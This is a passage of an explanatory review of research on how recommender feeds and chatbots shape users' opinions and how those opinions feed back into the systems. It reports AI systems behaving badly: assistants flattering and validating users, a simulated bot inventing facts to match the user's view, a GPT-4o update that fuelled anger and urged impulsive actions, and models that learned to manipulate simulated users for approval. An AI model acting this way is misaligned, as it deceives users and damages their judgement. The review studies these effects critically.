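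Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the personalised feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that ranked posts by stated preference might therefore give users a calmer but more one-sided feed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and these may not have included civil tweets from opponents that the user would have welcomed.

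The study captured one moment, and the algorithm influenced even its chronological feed, because people often follow accounts they first found through recommendations.

### A reminder to go to sleep

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a spring 2022 campaign in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The platform stopped the boost for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

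Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users, half of whom were eligible for the boost. About 18 per cent of the eligible users received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent across the whole eligible group, and total use rose by 2.18 per cent. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign, and total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks.

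The researchers estimated that the reminder raised late-night use by about 93 per cent among people who saw it because of the boost. This figure overstates the proportional increase because it is calculated by dividing by the average late-night use of a much wider group. That group includes people who never opened the app at that hour, whereas those who saw a boosted reminder were already using it then.

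Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new information about what users liked. Before it, the system may have shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminders prompted new responses, and the system then adjusted their feeds. In the model of Ana's feed, the recommender occasionally showed her articles from the less successful side to gather the same kind of information.

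The later feeds are consistent with this explanation. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations was about 4 per cent larger than in the control group for games, about 1 per cent larger for sports and nearly 2 per cent smaller for cars. The subjects that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking system did not select, hardly changed.

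But the users may have changed too. They watched a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the system choosing better videos within each category, although people who had got into the habit of staying up late might also watch more of everything. As the researchers' explanation predicts, the effects were larger among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

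The platform could have separated the two explanations by preventing the recommender from learning from the responses of some randomly chosen users. Without that comparison, the experiment is strong evidence that one small change in exposure can alter behaviour for weeks, but weaker evidence about whether the recommender, the users or both changed.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Few outsiders can follow a platform's users for years, so some researchers use real records to simulate what happens next. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulations on purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Its results do not come from an experiment on either platform.

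The "diversity paradox" is that recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making the whole group's choices less so. Suppose ten people each listen to a different artist. If a recommender leads them all to switch to the same three artists, each person hears three artists instead of one, but the group as a whole hears three instead of ten.

In the simulations, users took an item from the recommender's list with a fixed probability and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers retrained the recommender on these choices at regular intervals. When they compared users at the end, those with a higher probability of following recommendations appeared to have made more varied choices. But when they held that probability fixed and followed users over time, individual variety fell under every recommender and in both datasets, a decline that comparing users at a single date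 would have missed.

The recommender may not be responsible for all of the decline in variety. Barlacchi and colleagues report that the probability of following recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, not how it changed over time, so the rule for users' independent choices may also be contributing. Under that rule, 40 per cent of the items a user considered came from the user's own past favourites and another 40 per cent from items popular with everyone.

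### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on whether what users see changes what they think took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranked feed. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

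In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut exposure to sources that shared the user's politics by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). They detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs.

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged the first of these studies in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. They pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its ranking around the election, during the experiment. They estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by at least 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues defended their findings in a reply. They had already cautioned in their original paper that the results might differ at another time or with another ranking system.

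The random assignment is still valid despite this criticism, because Meta's changes did not determine who was in which group. But if Meta had temporarily made the ranked feed less harmful, a chronological feed would have had less to improve. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the feed of late 2020 than about Facebook's usual ranking.

Both experiments also began with people who had already used Facebook for some time, so any earlier influence on their opinions or on whom they followed was present in the treatment and control groups alike.

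### Half an hour on an imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built their own video site so that they could control the recommendations. Their four experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, had 8,883 participants. In the first three, participants watched a starting video and then chose four more, each time from four real YouTube recommendations. The balanced version offered two videos that agreed with the last one and two that disagreed, while the slanted version offered three that agreed and one that disagreed. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered questions about their views before and after.

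The slanted version changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than in the balanced version, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Almost none of the estimated effects on attitudes were distinguishable from zero. In one study, conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05 in the same direction.

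The researchers could reliably detect effects of between 0.02 and 0.04, which sounds precise. But the two versions of the site were less different than they appear, because the slant depended on the last video and so wore off when people changed sides. If someone chose at random on the slanted site, the chance of a video from the starting side would be

0.75, 0.625, 0.563 and 0.531

at the four successive choices. The average is about 0.62, compared with 0.50 on the balanced site. A difference of 12 percentage points over four choices is only about half a video.

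The starting video made a larger difference. Liu and colleagues gave some moderates a conservative starting video and others a liberal one. If people on the slanted site chose videos at random, the two groups would differ by almost two conservative videos out of five. The groups' attitudes differed by two or three times the smallest effect of changing the recommendations that the studies could reliably detect. If persuasion is proportional to the number of videos, the slanted recommendations should have had about a quarter of the starting video's effect, which would be too small to reliably detect.

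The experiments are strong evidence that a session of slanted recommendations does not radicalise ordinary viewers, though each video may still persuade people slightly.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become more extreme as a person watches. The researchers assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference, but moderates' views again depended on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative.

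### Moving hostile posts on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's own X feeds for a week, which is a stronger test than half an hour on an unfamiliar site (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Their browser extension intercepted the For You feed, and a language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted posts with at least four of the eight features as hostile.

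The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each treatment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study. Afterwards, they rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Measure | Hostile posts moved down (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
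|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Feelings towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger reported while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Both differences in feelings are about as large as three years of the recent rise in partisan hostility in the United States. This comparison doesn't show how long they last. Piccardi and colleagues gave the final survey the day after the experiment ended, and by then the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant.

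The confidence intervals also come close to zero, and they are too wide to show whether adding a hostile post does more harm than removing one does good. The similar size of the effects from a 91 per cent cut and a 23 per cent rise might suggest that it does.

The study found no significant change in likes, reposts, replies or time on X. Piccardi and colleagues infer that a platform could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement, but the figures for reposts are too imprecise to settle this. The repost rate was 1.07 per cent among people shown extra hostile posts and 0.52 per cent in the control group. A difference that large, if real, would greatly affect a recommender that learns from reposts.

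Guess and colleagues changed much more of the feed, for much longer, and found no such effect on feelings. A chronological feed alters many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post they expected to cause hostility.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

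If a feed's algorithm has lasting effects on users, turning it off may not reverse them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off, in an experiment run in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76 per cent of participants used X's algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study.

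The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. It promoted both liberal and conservative posts, but conservative ones more.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policy and current events, overall | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02, not significant |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 percentage points | +0.9, not significant |
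| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0, not significant |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8, not significant |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2, not significant |

Each column compares people who changed feeds with similar people who kept theirs. The two changes had clearly unequal effects. Reversing the overall shift by switching off would have produced an estimate of about −0.12, and the data rule out a reversal that large. Neither change affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the study was too small to compare groups reliably.

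Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Suppose Ana starts using the algorithmic feed, sees posts by an activist who opposes nuclear power, and follows that account. If she later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there. Someone who has used the algorithm for years will already follow many such accounts, so switching it off removes only part of its influence.

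Data on which accounts people followed support part of this explanation. Among people who switched the algorithm on, the mix of followed accounts shifted towards conservative activists. If these people had used a chronological feed at the end of the study, conservative accounts would have supplied a share of posts 9 percentage points higher than in the control group, a relative increase of 60 per cent. There was no such difference before the experiment.

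This is the best evidence so far of a lasting loop on a major platform. Exposure changed whom people followed, which changed what they would see even without the algorithm. But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so it did not test whether opinions persist after a return to the chronological feed. The evidence on feeds comes from the 599 people who ran the extension at the end, and only some of them had started on the chronological feed.

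Differences between the users of the two feeds may also account for some of the inequality. The algorithmic feed was the default, and those who chose the chronological feed were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the inequality, but a trait the researchers did not measure, such as a desire for control, could still make people both more likely to choose the chronological feed and more responsive to a change of feed.

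If switching the algorithm on changed opinions during the seven weeks by directly showing people different posts, then changes in whom they followed also can't explain the whole effect. To isolate the role of follows, researchers could switch the algorithm on for everyone in a group, switch it off later, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If follows sustain the new opinions, those opinions should fade faster in that half.

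The result may also explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and their participants kept the accounts they already followed. X under Elon Musk in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 differed in many other ways, so the explanation is plausible but untested on Facebook.

### From what people think to what they choose

The remaining arrow is selective exposure. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants in the most liberal and most conservative thirds of the sample chose videos from their own side 4.1 to 5.3 percentage points more often than chance would predict. In the model of Ana's feed, someone with an opinion of only 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the extreme, would favour her own side by 5 points. The model therefore seems to overstate how strongly people favour their own side, at least for these participants.

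Part of the reason may be that people could not always tell which side a video was on. When Liu and colleagues asked participants to guess a video's side from the recommendation page, participants did better than chance but found liberal videos about gun control particularly hard to identify. People may favour videos from their own side more strongly when they recognise the speaker or already subscribe to the channel.

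Other research suggests that people's existing preferences influence how much extreme or partisan content they consume. Liu and colleagues describe work by Annie Chen and others, who combined a national survey with records of what people watched on YouTube. Few people watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to subscribe to them already and to score higher on a measure of hostile sexism. In a 2023 study of Google Search, Ronald Robertson and colleagues found that the news people chose to engage with was more partisan than the news in their search results.

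These studies show that attitudes and choices are correlated, but upbringing, friends or earlier viewing could affect both, so the correlation doesn't show that changing a person's attitude changes their choices. To test this directly, researchers could persuade a random group of people about some issue away from the platform, for example in conversation, and then observe whether their clicks and feeds changed.

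Kalimeris and colleagues, who modelled how a recommender can amplify preferences, also tested a remedy on a large video recommender at Facebook. They reduced users' exposure to potentially objectionable content, and engagement rose by up to 2 per cent. If most users had developed a strong taste for this content, engagement should have fallen. But the test measured engagement rather than what people wanted, so it could have missed a small group with a growing taste for such videos among the many users who were glad to see fewer of them.

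### How much of the loop each experiment covers

| Study | Engagement to exposure | Exposure to thought | Thought to engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues (TikTok); Hosseinmardi and colleagues (YouTube) | Measured with bots | No | No |
| Milli and colleagues (Twitter) | Measured at one moment | Immediate reactions to tweets | No |
| Luo and colleagues (Chinese video platform) | Inferred from later feeds | No | No, behaviour only |
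| Guess and colleagues; Nyhan and colleagues (Meta) | No, researchers changed the feed | Measured | No |
| Liu and colleagues (imitation of YouTube) | Set by the researchers | Measured | Measured as a correlation |
| Piccardi and colleagues (X) | Partly overridden by the extension | Measured | Not separated from the effect of the posts |
| Gauthier and colleagues (X) | Measured through follows | Measured | Not separated from the effect of the posts |

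None of these studies shows a full loop in which feeds change beliefs and those beliefs change later feeds. Luo and colleagues come close to showing a loop through behaviour, since exposure changed engagement, and later feeds and engagement changed as well. Gauthier and colleagues also measured opinions, but they can't show that a new opinion led anyone to follow a new account. Ana might follow the activist because a post made her laugh, and change her mind about nuclear power weeks later or not at all. Exposure could then affect both her opinions and her follows without either affecting the other.

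None of the studies estimates a loop gain either. To do that, researchers would need to compare people whose feeds respond to them with people whose feeds stay fixed after the same initial push. They would also need to take several measurements, because a single survey after seven weeks can't show whether an effect has settled, is still growing or is already fading.

As in the panel studies of older media, averages can hide large changes in a few people. If a slanted feed moved one conservative in fifty by half the length of Liu and colleagues' scale, the average would rise by only 1% of the scale's length, which is less than their experiments could reliably detect.

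Trials that compare individuals also miss effects that reach both groups. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, treated and control users shared a recommender, which may have applied what it learned from one group to the other. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, creators write more of them, and users with chronological feeds see those posts too. Changing the feed for whole regions or language communities would capture more of this response than changing it for scattered individuals.

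## The same loop in chatbots and AI assistants

A feed can show Ana only posts that somebody has already written. A chatbot or AI assistant writes its reply after she has sent a message, so it can address the exact worry she has just described. In the notation of the feedback loop, her message becomes an input alongside the system's stored state:

reply(t) = h(s(t), message(t))

A recommender may run out of articles that oppose the nuclear plant near Ana's home, but an assistant can always write another argument against it. Ana tells the assistant what she thinks and often why, while a recommender has to infer her opinion from clicks, which may reflect anger or curiosity. Her wording also affects the assistant's answer. For example, "Why are reactors dangerous?" is likely to get a different reply from "How dangerous are reactors?"

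These abilities can make a loop self-correcting as well as reinforcing. An assistant can find the weak step in Ana's reasoning and explain it to her. A recommender could do this only if someone had already written a suitable post. Researchers worry that assistants will often do the opposite because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Conversation, memory and training

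Sycophancy can affect three feedback loops, which work over different periods.

| Loop | What carries the user's influence forward | Who gets the changed replies | Rough time for one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The messages so far | The same user | Seconds or minutes |
| Memory | Notes and summaries from earlier sessions | The same user | Days or weeks |
| Training | Users' ratings of replies | Everyone who uses the next version | Weeks or months |

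Within a conversation, Ana's doubts about the plant affect the assistant's reply, which affects what she writes next. The assistant may also store in memory that she distrusts the plant's owners and use this when she asks about her electricity bill a month later. In training, the developer adjusts the model using many people's ratings, including her thumbs-up for a reply.

### What an agreement is worth

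An invented example shows how agreement can build confidence. Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that officials did or did not hide a leak, and she trusts an assistant to be right about such questions 70 per cent of the time. If officials hid a leak, she expects the assistant to agree with her suspicion with probability 0.7. If they didn't, she expects it to agree with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, each agreement multiplies her odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

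new odds = old odds × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = old odds × 7/3

Five agreements turn even odds into about 69 to 1, or 98.6 per cent confidence.

But if the assistant always agrees, it is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right, so the ratio is 1 and her odds should stay even however often it agrees. Suppose it agrees automatically half of the time and otherwise gives a judgement that is right 70 per cent of the time. It then agrees with probability 0.85 when she is right and 0.65 when she is wrong. Five agreements should raise her odds only to about 3.8 to 1, a probability of 79 per cent.

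Ana's arithmetic is correct in all three cases. If she reaches 69 to 1 with a sycophantic assistant, her error is in what she believes about the assistant. She can make a similar error with an honest assistant by asking the same question five times, because the multiplication assumes that each answer is an independent judgement.

### Delusional spirals in a rational user

Some people have become certain of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project. One is that of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. To test whether sycophancy alone could produce such a spiral, the researchers simulated a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule.

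The user is trying to decide whether a claim is true, and starts at 50 per cent. In the simulations it is always true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70 per cent confident in the claim supports it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true answer and a 40 per cent chance of supporting the false one.
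3. With probability π, the bot replies sycophantically and reports whatever supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates, assuming that the bot is always impartial.

Each reported fact multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Chandra and colleagues counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became 99 per cent confident in the false answer within 100 rounds. To become that confident, the user must have heard at least twelve more facts supporting the false answer than supporting the true one. With an impartial bot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. With a bot that was always sycophantic, half of the 10,000 simulated users spiralled, because the opinion they stated first was as likely to be false as true.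 Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot even when π was only 0.1.

The feedback comes from the user's stated opinions. If q is the user's present confidence in the false answer, the rules imply that

P(next reply supports the false answer) = π·q + (1−π)·0.4

When π is 50 per cent, this passes one half once q exceeds 60 per cent. Above that point, the replies tend to lead the user further from the truth, and below it they tend to lead the user back. Two users with the same bot can therefore become certain of opposite answers, much as an early lead in clicks could settle the direction of Ana's feed. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π between 50 and 70 per cent for leading models, but they treat this range as a rough guide.

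False information can mislead people even without validation, so the researchers also simulated a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This bot caused fewer spirals than the validating bot at every level of π above zero. In the model, then, validating the user's opinion does more harm than inventing facts at random.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to let the bot report only true facts. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the bot could still choose the fact that best fitted the user's view. With an undecided user, an always-sycophantic bot limited to true facts supports the false answer 40 per cent of the time, as often as an impartial one. Once the user is 90 per cent confident in the false answer, the sycophantic bot supports it 59 per cent of the time. The simulation may make this remedy look better than it is,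 because the bot had only two facts to choose from. With ten, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one supported the false answer, and a real assistant can draw on far more than ten.

The other remedy was to tell users that the bot might be sycophantic. These users estimated π from its replies and discounted them accordingly. They spiralled much less often, and they soon detected a bot that was sycophantic most of the time. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot. A bot limited to true facts misled informed users more than one that made up false ones, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

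The remaining danger for informed users is small. If bots vary as these users expect, a general result in probability theory limits the average risk of a catastrophic spiral across bots to about 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. They also point out that Brooks kept spiralling after he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy, so real users may not discount flattery as thoroughly as simulated ones.

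The model's main contribution is to show that a spiral can occur even when the user reasons well and the bot is not trying to persuade anyone. Chandra and colleagues also argue that real people could resist a spiral no better than an ideal reasoner. That is less convincing, because friends, newspapers, earlier convictions or closing the application could protect someone who reasons badly, and the model includes none of these.

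Case reports fit the mechanism but can't show how common it is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports, about half of them from the people affected. The chatbot validated the person's beliefs in 59 reports and challenged them in 3, while most reports recorded neither. People whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea would have had little reason to submit a report.

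### What one conversation does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

In the most realistic of the three experiments that followed, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25 per cent more in the right afterwards. They were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, but they rated the assistant's replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment had no group that talked to neither assistant, so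 part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic assistant persuading people that they had been wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, added that missing comparison and reached a more reassuring result. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision with no assistant, an ordinary one, or one the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

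The ordinary assistant gave 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap less, but did not detectably widen it.

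Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the facts and opposing arguments in the replies while discounting the flattery. Opinions converged more when the assistant stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant also made people more accurate. These participants resembled the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations more than the naive one. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned what to expect from it.

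The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a sycophantic assistant generally pushes people towards extremes. It is less informative about long conversations about a grievance, because the decisions were short and self-contained, and few people have much pride at stake in a stock-market forecast.

Evidence on other kinds of questions is mixed. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues found that standard models did not change attitudes to four political issues, although deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to solve a puzzle by discovering a hidden rule. In such puzzles, people tend to test only examples that fit their first guess, and Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI can strengthen this habit.

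### Memory and weeks of use

Memory can increase sycophancy by giving the assistant more of the user's views to agree with. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models on two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Agreement rose most when the model had a stored profile of the user, by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more closely only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations.

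The way an assistant stores its memories can also affect how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read the earlier conversations directly with models that used software to extract and retrieve the important parts. The models with extracted memories were more sycophantic, and the extraction step accounted for much of the increase. One possible reason is that a short note such as "Ana distrusts the plant's owners" records her opinion but not the doubts she expressed with it.

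Both studies test only the system's side of the loop. In *Tailored to you*, which looks at the user's side, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the assistant had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

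People felt closer to the assistant over time and found it more competent and useful, but these changes were similar in all three groups. Personalisation had no detectable effect on closeness or on how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the assistant. However, the number of personal details people disclosed rose faster from day to day with the version that had a memory. That could strengthen a memory loop, since each disclosure gives the assistant more material for the next conversation. The extra increase was small, about one more detail for every ten sessions of growth, and the researchers did not correct this exploratory result for the number of outcomes they tested.

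Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes common to all groups to repeated exposure. But everyone used an assistant, so the study can't rule out that answering the same questions five days in a row also had an effect. Five days is also a short time to build up a memory of someone.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, in which 1,364 Americans either had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI assistant over three weeks or used no assistant. The assistants, all based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, were sycophantic, neutral or challenging. They kept no memory between conversations, so any change that built up over the three weeks must have been in the users.

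| Outcome | Sycophantic assistant compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the assistant as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Certainty about one's own views | No significant difference |
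| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

Users of the sycophantic assistant also felt increasingly understood by it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that social satisfaction tended to be lower when the gap narrowed between how well people felt the assistant understood them and how well they felt other people did. They suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

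The trial gives little support to the idea that ordinary users grow more and more certain, although the researchers chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm. It does suggest another loop, in which people who find an assistant more understanding than their friends turn to it more often. Participants could not do so in the trial because the researchers fixed the number of conversations. In a separate study, 54.6 per cent of the 500 people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

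Observational research follows people who choose how much they use a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice, and 439 answered the second survey. Those who used a chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to be using one later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less contact with people. Lonely or unhappy people may also be more likely to keep using a companion, so the study can't establish which came first.

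### Training on users' approval

The clearest documented case of the training loop is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

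OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a message, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

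The company then tried the new model on a small share of users, who appeared to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the users' response. Users' approval was therefore both a reward during training and a reason to release the result, so a reply that pleased people by agreeing with them could do well at both stages.

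The mistake reached far more people than a recommender's wrong inference about one user would. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit all of them. But the company responded to complaints by reversing the update within days, so a slower, self-correcting loop limited the damage. OpenAI's account doesn't show that the update changed what users believed, or that changed beliefs affected their later ratings.

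In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues studied a more extreme version of this loop by training language models on feedback from simulated users. They found that the models could learn to manipulate users to win their approval. As with myopic recommenders, this kind of training can change people without rewarding the system for planning to change them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) describes three ways in which users' liking for agreement could increase sycophancy. People may choose sycophantic assistants more often, developers may have little commercial reason to make them less sycophantic, and training on user ratings may directly reinforce the behaviour.

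How far this goes depends on whether users always want more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their more sycophantic assistant seemed less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. The preference Ibrahim and colleagues found is consistent with these results, because they compared a sycophantic assistant with one from which they had removed most affirming language. Users may like a moderate amount of agreement, in which case training on their approval would increase agreement only up to that level.

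### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

An AI system can also strengthen a bias by learning from people's judgements, even if it isn't designed to please anyone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

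The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers. It classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad. Training a network to match as many answers as possible can lead it to exaggerate in this way. If 53 per cent of people call an ambiguous picture sad, the network will match the most answers by calling it sad every time. To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with the same slight majority of "more sad", and it classified every set as more sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with that same majority, it did not exaggerate.

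A new group of people judged sets of faces on their own and then with the network. In each trial with the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. The share of sets they called more sad *before* seeing the network's answer rose from 50 per cent at the start to 61 per cent by the end. A parallel chain in which people learned from other people did not increase the bias. People also learned less bias from the network when the researchers told them its answers came from a person, which suggests they gave extra weight to a machine's judgement.

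This is good evidence that a small human bias can grow as it passes through an AI system and back to people. But the experiment did not complete the loop, because Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the second group's answers. If they had, the bias might have grown further or levelled off. They also deliberately used sets of faces that were hard to judge. And they report that people's judgement improved when they worked with an accurate AI.

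### Lock-in across a population

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole population's beliefs could become fixed if millions of people learn from a model that also learns from them. Suppose Ana tells an assistant what she thinks, and the developer trains the next version on her view and everyone else's. When she hears the combined view from the new version, she treats it as independent support, although her own opinion is part of it. Her opinion strengthens, and the developer collects it and counts it again.

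In their model, one AI system and N−1 people all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person receives a new piece of evidence at every step. The system gives each person's reported confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's confidence a weight of λ₂. The population locks in if

(N−1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the loop gain for confidence. Each extra unit of confidence in the system's estimate adds λ₂ to each person's confidence, and each of the N−1 people adds λ₁ times that amount back to the system's. When the gain is above 1, the confidence that comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and soon makes no difference. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

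Qiu and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, the population's estimate has no chance of settling on exactly the true value. A large population could still settle very close to it, because errors in different people's early evidence partly cancel out. A large error is more likely if everyone starts with the same bias, or if the truth later changes. The model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people, and the researchers acknowledge that people may give less weight to a view that combines millions of others.

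To test the idea, the researchers ran a simulation in which 100 agents based on a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information came from them. After 200 rounds on one topic, two opposing camps had merged into a single narrow range of opinion. The researchers also studied records of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages showed sudden and lasting falls after new versions came out, but also some increases over time. New versions also attract new users and new uses, so these falls are weak evidence that anyone's beliefs narrowed.

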